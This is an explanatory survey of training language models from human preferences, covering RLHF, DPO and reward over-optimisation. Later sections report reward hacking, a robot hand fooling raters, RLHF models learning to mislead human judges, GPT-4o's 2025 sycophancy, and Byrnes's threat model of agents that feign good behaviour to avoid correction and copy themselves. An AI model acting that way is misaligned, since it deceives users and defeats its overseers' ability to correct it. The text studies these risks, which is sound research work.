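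In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to flip backwards, land upright and repeat the movement from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time. The developers spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand, and thought the resulting backflip was much less elegant. Another simulated robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons.

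These demonstrations are informal evidence, because the researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged success from videos. For a more exact test, they used tasks that already had a reward and hid it from the learner. In eight robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons made by a program that knew the true reward, the learner did slightly better than with the true reward itself, perhaps because the reward model also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to success.

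The Atari games were harder. Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 human comparisons for each of seven games and also tried comparisons made by a program that knew the score. The human comparisons usually worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse.

| Game | Result compared with training on the true score |
|---|---|
| Beam Rider, Pong | Equal or close, with 3,300 comparisons by the program |
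| Seaquest | Close in the end, but slower to learn, with comparisons by the program |
| Q\*bert | Close in the end with comparisons by the program, but failed to beat the first level with human ones |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Large improvement during training, but never equal with comparisons by the program |
| Enduro | Better with human comparisons |

In Enduro, a racing game, the learner rarely overtook another car by chance, so it seldom received points. Human raters also rewarded it for getting closer to other cars, which gave it something to learn from. In Q\*bert, the short clips may have hurt performance because they could be confusing to watch. Each human result comes from a single training run, so some differences between games could be due to luck.

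People judged less than 1 per cent of the learner's experience. The settings for Atari give a more exact figure. Each comparison showed two clips of 25 steps, and training lasted 50 million steps, so people saw at most

5,500 × 2 × 25 / 50,000,000 = 0.55 per cent

of them. This is about 5 hours of play out of 926. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about 36 dollars at the US minimum wage, compared with about 25 dollars for the computing.

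A Turing test conversation takes much longer to judge than a clip. At five minutes each, 5,500 conversations would take about 458 hours. That is still less than half a per cent of the 107,000 hours needed to judge one conversation for each game AlphaGo's policy played. However, we can't infer from the Atari results how many verdicts a conversational reward model would need.

People also had to keep judging as the policy changed. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that had learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so rallies went on indefinitely.

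### Learning what to do and how to do it

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) turned this approach into a general research programme. It proposed using a reward model to learn what the user wants and reinforcement learning to learn how to achieve it. A developer can then check the two parts separately, or switch to a better learning algorithm and keep the reward model.

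The programme assumes that a network can learn people's intentions accurately enough from their feedback, even if nobody can define those intentions. It also assumes that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues give yes-or-no questions as an exception, because checking a bare "yes" can be as hard as answering the question. They do not claim the programme is certain to succeed.

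The backflip fits the second assumption well, since few people could control Hopper's joints to perform one but anyone can recognise one. Conversation is different because people converse without effort, and imitation learning can use records of their conversations. Human judgement becomes more useful once a model has learned most of the behaviour by imitation and its remaining faults are hard to describe.

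### The penalty and the best policy

A language model already writes well before it meets a reward model, so developers try to keep most of its behaviour. They use the same kind of penalty as the Diplomacy programs. Papers on language models usually write π for the policy and π_ref for the *reference policy*, the model at the start of this training. For a given prompt, the policy should maximise

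*J*(π) = E[*r*(*y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β takes the place of λ. The best policy has the same form as in Diplomacy:

π\*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) · exp( *r*(*y*)/β ) / *Z*

where *Z* is the sum of π_ref(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β) over all possible replies and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The proof is short. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

*r*(*y*) = β log [ π\*(*y*)/π_ref(*y*) ] + β log *Z*

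Putting this into the objective gives

*J*(π) = β log *Z* − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to send either of two replies, and the better one scores 1 and the other 0. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the probability of the better reply by e² ≈ 7.39 and leaves the other unchanged, then rescales both so that they sum to 1. The better reply ends up with a probability of 7.39/8.39, or about 88 per cent. The table compares this policy with two alternatives.

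| Probability of the better reply | Average score | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 88% | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

With β = 1, the best policy sends the better reply 73 per cent of the time, which is also the share of raters who prefer it. With β = 0.1, it does so more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

With only two replies, one can calculate the best policy directly. For real text, *Z* has far too many terms. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²²⁵ possible texts of 48 tokens. Reinforcement learning avoids the sum by drawing samples from the policy and raising the probability of those with a high value of

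*r*(*y*) − β log [ π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*) ]

The second term grows as training makes a reply more likely than it was under the reference policy. A reply that becomes ten times as likely loses 2.3β points.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) was an early demonstration that the method could greatly improve a language model. The researchers chose summarization because people can judge summaries but no formula does so reliably. Their data were posts from the discussion site Reddit, each with a summary by its author. After filtering, 123,169 posts remained, with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens.

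The researchers first trained a model to imitate the summaries that people had written of their own posts. Paid raters then compared pairs of summaries of the same post, and the researchers later released 64,832 of these comparisons. The reward model began as a copy of the imitation model, with a new output layer that produced a single score. Finally, the researchers used PPO to train the policy to increase the score of its complete summaries, minus the KL penalty. The penalty kept the policy from settling on one kind of summary and from writing summaries unlike any that the reward model had seen.

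Raters preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the original writers' own 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for an imitation model about ten times as large. A policy with 6.7 billion parameters did better still. Raters tended to like longer summaries, and this policy's were longer than the writers', but they still won about 65 per cent of comparisons after a correction for length. This is strong evidence that training on a learned reward can make a policy better than the human examples it started from.

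The reward model had learned more than a few simple cues. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2 per cent of the time. On news articles, which it had never trained on, it agreed with raters 66.5 per cent of the time, almost as often as raters agreed with each other (66.9 per cent). But it was biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, the reward model scored the new version higher only 62.6 per cent of the time, while human raters preferred it 76.4 per cent of the time. Optimising an early reward model too strongly also made the summaries worse.

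The learned scores predicted raters' preferences better than ROUGE, the automatic measure that had led Salesforce's model to write sentence fragments. ROUGE matched raters' preferences about 57 per cent of the time on summaries by imitation models, but only about 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, on summaries by the improved policies. The reward models still matched raters' preferences 62 per cent of the time on the improved policies' summaries.

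The comparisons took thousands of hours of raters' time, and training the larger policy took about 320 days of graphics-processor time, spread over many machines. The researchers also had to supervise the raters closely. In an earlier project at OpenAI, raters had approved of summaries that the researchers considered poor. This time, the researchers wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. Raters agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time.

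### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to almost any request that a customer might type. They started with GPT-3, a language model with up to 175 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained to predict text, and hired about 40 contractors. The training had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote model answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
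2. Contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict their preferences.
3. PPO trained the policy on about 31,000 prompts, with scores from the reward model and a KL penalty. Nobody had to judge the replies in this step.

Rankings gave the researchers more data for the same reading time. A ranking of four replies contains six comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. But these comparisons overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they processed all the comparisons for a prompt together.

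Contractors preferred the replies of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They also preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took about 1.6 per cent as much computation as GPT-3's original training.

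Contractors agreed with each other on 73 per cent of comparisons. Reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from with 72.4 per cent accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6 per cent. A reward model therefore predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would have. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had.

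Training InstructGPT did not require a computable value function or a formula for a good answer. PPO used a value network, but this network started as a copy of the reward model and learned its estimates during training. Each prompt and reply formed a separate episode, as in many methods for language models, so the policy received no reward for how a conversation developed afterwards.

The method is still used. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) names RLHF and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as the two usual ways to train a language model after it has learned to predict text. Developers now often replace some of the human raters with other models.

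### Direct Preference Optimization

RLHF with PPO is complicated because it usually involves a policy, a reference policy, a reward model and a value network, and the policy has to write new replies throughout training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF but needs no separate reward model and no new replies during training.

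It uses the formula for the best policy in reverse. That formula gives the score of a reply as β log[π\*(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)] + β log *Z*. All replies to the same prompt share the same *Z*, so it disappears when one score is subtracted from another. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference, which gives

P(A preferred to B) = σ( β log [π\*(A)/π_ref(A)] − β log [π\*(B)/π_ref(B)] )

The right-hand side contains only the probabilities that the two language models give to the two replies, which a program can easily calculate. DPO replaces π\* with the policy in training and minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the equation gives to the raters' choices. Liu and colleagues describe this as maximum likelihood estimation, a standard statistical method for finding the policy that makes the observed choices most probable.

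In the earlier example, the reference policy sends A and B equally often and 73 per cent of raters prefer A. The difference inside the sigmoid must then equal 1. With β = 0.5, A has to be e² ≈ 7.39 times as likely as B, so the policy sends A about 88 per cent of the time, the same result that RLHF gave in two stages.

Each update makes the preferred reply more likely and the other less likely, with a weight that depends on how wrong the policy's implied scores are. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so the weight is 0.5. The weight falls to 0.27 once the preferred reply's implied score is one point higher than the other's. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the language model could produce degenerate text.

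"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO did, and it did as well or better on summaries and single replies in dialogue.

DPO is best described as a supervised method for solving a reinforcement-learning problem, so whether it counts as reinforcement learning depends on whether the term refers to the problem or the method. Rafailov and colleagues call it "RL-free", and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also contrasts it with reinforcement learning. During training, the policy takes no actions and receives no rewards. It learns from a fixed set of labelled pairs, much as a classifier does. But it solves the same problem as RLHF, which is to maximise an expected reward minus a penalty.

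If a machine trained with DPO passed the Turing test, its success would show that human judgements can replace a computable reward, but not that the machine had to learn by trial and error.

RLHF and DPO reach the same optimum only under ideal conditions. In RLHF, the reward model can score replies that no rater has seen, and the policy learns from those scores. DPO gets no direct information about replies outside its dataset. Liu and colleagues conclude that the better choice depends on the data and the models. A separate reward model can help when comparisons are scarce or the assumptions about preferences are wrong, whereas DPO is most attractive when the policy network can represent people's preferences well. Developers can also run DPO repeatedly, each time collecting comparisons of the latest policy's replies, which restores some of RLHF's trial and error.

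### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding five points to the score of every reply to a prompt doesn't change any of the predicted preferences. Comparisons therefore determine scores only up to a constant, which may differ between prompts. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this constant doesn't affect the best policy either, so it does no harm when each prompt has one reply.

A high score learned from comparisons may belong to the better of two bad replies, because raters can agree on which reply is better even if neither would pass as human. To give the scores a fixed point, Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. shifted them so that human-written texts scored zero on average. A machine reply with a score of 1 should then be preferred to a human text with a score of 0 in 73 per cent of comparisons.

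The constant can also matter in a long conversation. If the policy earns a score for every reply, adding one point to each score rewards it for prolonging the conversation. Comparisons between conversations of equal length cannot show whether that extra point should be included.

The score difference a reward model learns depends on how reliable the raters are. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the true difference by a number for each rater's reliability. If the true difference is 1 and the raters' reliability is 0.5, 62 per cent of them choose the better reply, compared with 73 per cent at a reliability of 1. A reward model that ignores reliability would estimate the difference as 0.5, and the policy would learn a weaker preference.

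The scores can hide disagreement between raters. Suppose that 60 per cent of raters choose reply A nine times out of ten, and the other 40 per cent choose reply B nine times out of ten. A then receives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58 per cent of the votes, which gives a score difference of about 0.32. The difference would be the same if every rater chose A 58 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1 and two replies that start out equally likely, the best policy sends A about 96 per cent of the time, even though 40 per cent of raters strongly prefer B.

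More votes from the same population do not solve this problem. Liu and colleagues argue that researchers first have to decide whether to estimate an average preference, a particular group's preference, or each person's preference separately. Some datasets, such as PRISM, now make such choices possible by recording who gave each judgement. PRISM covers 1,500 people in 75 countries. InstructGPT's contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and usually only one of them judged each comparison. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers' instructions and the customers' choice of prompts also influenced what the model learned.

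Averaging is less of a problem for the Turing test than for music or advice, because Turing's forecast was about an average interrogator. The criteria given to raters are a more serious obstacle. InstructGPT's contractors looked for helpful, truthful and harmless answers, and an answer that meets those criteria can still reveal that a machine wrote it. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT wrote that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Most people would say that the pumpkin gets smashed. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged like this partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims.

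Researchers could keep the Bradley–Terry loss and the KL penalty but ask raters which text seems more human instead of which answer is better. Raters could compare the machine-written sides of two transcripts, or see a human transcript next to a machine's and say which is which. Unlike a discriminator, the resulting reward model would learn from what people believe about the origin of a text, including their mistakes. It could therefore score a machine above a real person, and training on that score could make the machine more convincing than the people it imitates.

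## What goes wrong under strong optimisation of a learned judge

A reward model can train a policy to outperform the human examples it started from, as long as it gives higher scores to outputs that people prefer. No reward model always does this. InstructGPT's reward model predicted the wrong choice in more than a quarter of comparisons, even for the contractors whose choices it had been trained on. Such errors do little harm if the model only grades ordinary replies, but training makes high-scoring replies more common whatever the reason for their scores. Replies that the reward model overrates therefore become more common along with the good ones, and with enough training they can replace the good ones.

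### How an accurate judge can mislead

A small example, adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), shows how this happens. A machine has three possible replies to a question. People find reply A acceptable 90 per cent of the time, reply B 60 per cent and reply C 40 per cent. At the start, the machine sends A and B 49 per cent of the time each and C only 2 per cent. The reward model's score depends partly on what people accept and partly on a cheerful tone that people do not care about:

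*r* = 0.6 × (true acceptance) + 0.4 × (cheerful tone)

Suppose the tone counts as 1 for C and 0 for A and B. The scores are then 0.54 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.64 for C.

The reward model gives the worst reply, C, the highest score, but a routine check would hardly reveal this. Because C is so rare, the model correctly ranks 92 per cent of pairs of different replies drawn from the starting policy. The table shows the best policy for this reward under a KL penalty of strength λ, calculated with the same formula as in the Diplomacy programs.

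| Penalty λ | A | B | C | Average score | Average acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 74% |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 82% |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 78% |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 47% |

Moderate optimisation helps, mainly because A replaces B. Weakening the penalty leads to over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while acceptance falls, eventually far below its starting level. Liu and colleagues conclude that a reward model has to be reliable on the outputs that training will reach, as well as on those people have already labelled. They note that training has led to repetitive, wordy and stylistically exaggerated text that reward models scored highly and people disliked.

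### Errors of the model, the raters and the target

When developers train a chatbot for the Turing test by asking raters to compare transcripts, errors can come from the reward model, the raters or the question the raters are asked. The reward model may predict the raters' choices wrongly, for instance by giving high scores to very long replies that no rater would pick. Even if it predicts every choice correctly, the raters may prefer a transcript that reads well only because nobody in it asked an awkward question, a mistake they would correct if they knew more. Finally, the developers may ask which partner was more pleasant, when the test depends on which one seems human. Even perfect answers to that question would train the machine towards the wrong target.

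Whether a rater's mistake is a problem depends on the task. An assistant that persuades people of a false medical claim has failed, however highly they rate it. In the Turing test, the machine succeeds when the interrogator mistakes it for a person. Rater error is a problem for the Turing test only when someone who is easier to fool judges in the interrogator's place.

### Measuring over-optimisation with an artificial judge

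Tracking how true quality rises and falls during training requires many human verdicts at every stage, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" judge labelled pairs of replies, always marking the higher-scoring reply as preferred.

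The researchers produced 100,000 of these comparisons and kept a tenth for checking. They trained stand-in judges of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each stand-in and recorded the gold scores of its replies.

They used two methods of optimisation. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy writes *n* replies and the stand-in picks the one it scores highest, so the policy itself needs no further training. The divergence between the chosen replies and the policy's ordinary ones is

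KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues measured distance from the starting policy by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, and shifted the scores so that the starting policy had an average of zero. The gold score *R* then followed two simple curves:

Best-of-n: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

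The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method, and β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty in RLHF. Roughly, α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how fast the stand-in's errors reduce the gain.

For best-of-n, the true score peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where its slope, α − 2β*d*, is zero. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the score peaks at *d* = 2 and returns to its starting value at *d* = 4.

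| Replies to choose from (*n*) | KL | *d* | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

With these constants, drawing too many replies in best-of-n does fairly little harm. A developer who draws 1,000 replies instead of 147 wastes computing time but loses only 5 per cent of the gain, and hardly anyone would draw 24 million.

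Reinforcement learning has no such natural brake. Its curve peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at *d* = exp(α/β). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the true score peaks at 1.36 when *d* is 2.7 and falls to zero when *d* is 7.4. The formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, where it gives an infinite slope. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the danger of a given divergence depends on the method. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal stand-in scores, the results looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

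The curves describe the data and do not follow from a theory. However, the researchers chose the best-of-n formula from results with *n* up to 1,000, and it successfully predicted results for *n* up to 60,000.

Larger stand-in judges had smaller values of β and allowed more optimisation before quality fell. Training on more comparisons also helped, although stand-ins of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. Using four times as many comparisons improved the stand-ins substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not improve them. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence. This suggests that a more capable policy does not exploit a judge sooner, but Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes.

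### Why the true score falls

Random noise in the scores cannot easily explain the fall. Suppose that a stand-in's score is the true score *X* plus independent noise *Z*, and that both follow normal distributions. Among replies with a certain score, the expected true gain is then a fixed share of the apparent gain:

Var(*X*) / [ Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*) ]

If the two variances are equal, a reply that scores 4 points above the mean is on average only 2 points better than the mean. Quality therefore rises half as much as the score, but further optimisation still improves it.

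Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the comparisons, and the extra length doesn't improve them or makes them worse. The researchers had seen optimised policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

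The setup defined the gold judge's scores as the truth, so two of the three faults, rater errors and a wrong target, could not occur. The stand-ins were also similar in design to the gold judge, which may have made its verdicts easier for them to learn than people's verdicts. The policies of 2022 weren't capable enough to manipulate a judge deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might not hold for policies that are.

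### How far a given number of comparisons can go

The 2022 experiments produced no clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the KL divergence that the developers allow, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√ min( log *M*, *K* )

The tests of this rule used a gold judge of 70 billion parameters and stand-in judges of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each of 1,000 prompts, a fixed policy wrote 600 replies, which formed 300 separate pairs, for up to 300,000 comparisons in all. The rule explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results. It held for both best-of-n and direct reweighting of the policy, with or without noise in the labels.

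A simplified model explains the square-root growth that Gao and colleagues saw at the start of their curves. Suppose the true quality of replies follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that stays within a divergence of *K* can then gain at most *K*/*t* + *t*σ²/2 for any positive number *t*. This limit is smallest at *t* = √(2*K*)/σ, where it equals σ√(2*K*).

The number of comparisons sets a second limit. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* replies, and the policy has no information about any others, so it can't do better than pick the best of those 2*M*. The gap between the best of many draws from a normal distribution and the average grows very slowly with the number of draws. If every comparison is relevant to the prompt, the exact bound is σ√(2 log(1 + 2*M*)), which is 4.3σ for 5,500 comparisons and 4.8σ for 55,000. At five minutes each, the extra comparisons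 would take people more than 4,000 hours and raise the bound by 12 per cent.

Developers should therefore let the divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons justify increasing *K* by log 10, or about 2.3. Further divergence changes the policy without adding information about what people prefer. The bound levels off rather than falling because it describes the best use of the data, and actual training can do worse. The simplified model also ignores similarities between real replies, which can let a reward model learn something about replies nobody has compared. Like the earlier experiments, these experiments used a model as the source of truth, so they concern only reward-model error.

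Over-optimisation also occurs in methods other than PPO. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds it in RLHF, in DPO and in methods that only select among finished replies. It can begin before training has made one full pass through the data.

### People who approve of the wrong thing

A perfect reward model would copy the mistakes of its raters. In one of the 2017 experiments on learning from comparisons, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. Raters watched from a single camera, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. OpenAI reported that adding thick white lines to the scene solved the problem by helping raters estimate depth. *When Your AIs Deceive You* uses this example to illustrate that RLHF can encourage any bad behaviour that looks better to the raters than it is.

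Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the same effect in text. They used a standard RLHF procedure to train language models on two tasks, answering difficult questions about a text and writing programs. They then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure the raters' mistakes.

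RLHF made the models more convincing but no better at answering questions or writing programs. The rate at which raters accepted wrong answers as right rose by 24.1 per cent for the questions and 18.3 per cent for the programs. Nobody had trained the models to deceive, and a technique for detecting models deliberately made to mislead did not work on them. The raters' time limit probably made them easier to fool, but paid raters usually work quickly too.

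For the Turing test, this is evidence that training on human approval can make a machine more convincing even when its answers do not improve. A machine trained on transcripts might still fail to convince an interrogator, because readers of a transcript, like the raters of the robot hand, can judge only what they are shown, while an interrogator can ask a question to check a suspicion.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

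On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that had been trained with a poorly chosen reward. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The problem was clear by Sunday the 27th, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

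According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies. It called this an early assessment and did not report an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

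OpenAI had tested the model before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reaction. That reaction was not independent of the training reward, because any tendency people have to like flattery would raise both the reward and the result of a user trial.

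The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier explanation from OpenAI, which admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up may accurately record that a user enjoyed a reply but be weak evidence that the advice will serve them well. On this account, the main fault was optimising for the wrong target, although a user who mistakes flattery for good judgement is also making a rater error.

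This risk remains even when a program can compute the reward. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) trained models with such rewards and mentions a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

### Remedies for reward-model error

The usual precaution is a KL penalty. In the example with three replies, acceptance was 82 per cent with the penalty and 47 per cent without it. But Gao and colleagues found that the penalty gave no benefit beyond that of stopping training early. At any given divergence, it raised the stand-in's score but left the gold score unchanged. The researchers cautioned that the result might depend on their training settings.

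Both a penalty and early stopping limit how far the policy can go, but developers still have to choose the limit. They cannot use the stand-in's score to do so, because it keeps rising after actual performance peaks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning: From First Principles to Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends testing the final system on human judgements that were not used in training. For the Turing test, developers could save several versions of the policy and have interrogators talk to each. They would need about 200 conversations per version, or some 16 hours, to distinguish success rates of 50 and 60 per cent by two standard errors. That is feasible, unlike using interrogators for every reward.

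An *ensemble* is a group of reward models trained on different samples of the data or from different starting points. Where their scores differ, at least one model must be wrong, so developers can use the lowest score or subtract a penalty for disagreement. Suppose two further reward models in the example have not learned to reward a cheerful tone and give C a score of 0.24. The lowest score for C is now well below A's, so training no longer favours C. If all three models have learned the same mistake, they all give C 0.64 and the ensemble does not help. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies from 2023 to 2025 in which ensembles or similarly cautious scoring reduced over-optimisation. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists a related approach that merges several reward models into one.

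Fresh human labels address the cause more directly, because people judge the unfamiliar outputs as the policy begins to produce them. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve for reinforcement learning. If the developers divide the total distance *d* into *k* equal stages and train a new reward model before each, the final true score should increase by

β*d* log *k*

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and *d* = 4, the true score under a single reward model has already peaked and fallen to 1.2. Two stages give 2.6 and four give 4.0. Each doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount, so each further round of labels adds less than the one before. The estimate assumes that α and β stay constant and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* likewise describes retraining as a way to slow over-optimisation, with diminishing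 gains.

Good practical evidence supports the general idea, since both the reward model for Pong and the discriminators for text worked worse when they stopped learning during training.

### Remedies for rater error and wrong targets

None of these measures helps if the raters are fooled. More labels from the same camera angle would only have repeated the mistaken judgement that the robot hand was grasping the object, and every member of an ensemble would have learned the same mistake. Giving the raters better information did help. Raters of text could similarly be given more time, access to sources or a program that runs the code. For the Turing test, raters could be allowed to ask questions, which would bring them closer to real interrogators but make each judgement slower.

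Correcting a wrong target requires measuring something different, rather than measuring the same thing more accurately. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and block a release over behaviour problems even if user trials looked good. These steps are sensible for known faults, but they offer less protection against faults that nobody has thought to test for.

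### The "Era of Experience" dispute

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that most language models learn from people who assess an output before anyone knows its consequences. If an expert judges a cake recipe only by reading it, a learner rewarded by that judgement can't discover a recipe that is better than the expert realises. Silver and Sutton would instead reward the learner for what happens afterwards, such as whether the person who ate the cake enjoyed it. They call such rewards *grounded*.

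The paper's best evidence comes from mathematics. AlphaProof, a program from Google DeepMind, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by reinforcement learning with a proof checker. It later became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Outside mathematics, the paper cites the many measurable quantities in the world, including exam results, heart rate, energy use and profit.

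A single measurement would be a crude goal, so Silver and Sutton propose combining many under a user's control. If someone asks to get fitter, a neural network could turn heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken into a reward. The user would report how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the network. The agent would learn from plentiful measurements, and a small amount of human feedback would correct the goal. They argue that a bad reward would then be a temporary problem. If an agent began to do something harmful in pursuit of its goal, people would show concern, and the reward would change before the damage became serious. They compare this to how people revise targets that others have learned to game, and they concede that it cannot guarantee perfect alignment.

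They also write that RLHF avoided the need for value functions by using human experts instead of machine-estimated values. This is only partly right, because InstructGPT's training still included a learned value network.

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful future systems will probably learn in roughly this way, but objects that the proposed rewards would make them dangerous. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. One rewarded for a user's Spanish exam results could bribe or threaten the examiner. Adding human feedback to the reward gives the agent a reason to obtain good feedback by any means, including force.

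In his view, letting users adjust the mixture does not help if every available mixture rewards something that is harmful when a very capable agent pursues it.

Byrnes accepts that developers can fix such problems today by switching the agent off, changing the reward and trying again. He expects this to work for a long time and to produce impressive and profitable systems, but it would stop working once an agent could plan well enough to foresee the correction. Such an agent would treat a developer who might change its goal as an obstacle, and its best plan might be to behave well until nobody can interfere. The agent might also act on its learned estimates of value, which can differ from the real reward in new situations. If it then did something irreversible, such as copying itself to other computers, it would be too late to correct those estimates.

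Byrnes does not think the same of current language models. They take most of their behaviour from human text, so he regards their apparent kindness as some evidence of real kindness. An agent that learned almost everything from reward would have learned little from human text. He believes that a safe reward probably exists but that nobody knows how to write it.

Neither side has experiments on agents as capable as those in dispute. They disagree mainly about whether people can correct a reward faster than an agent can exploit it. Silver and Sutton's argument is strong where harm is visible, gradual and reversible, as with a fitness plan that leaves the user exhausted. It is much weaker where the agent can hide the harm or control the feedback, and their paper doesn't explain how to prevent that. One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway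 to build extremely capable systems, in which case they would have the tools for alignment in time. Byrnes replied that ordinary corrections would probably deal with dishonesty in 2025's models, but that he was concerned with systems in which reinforcement learning plays a far more central role.

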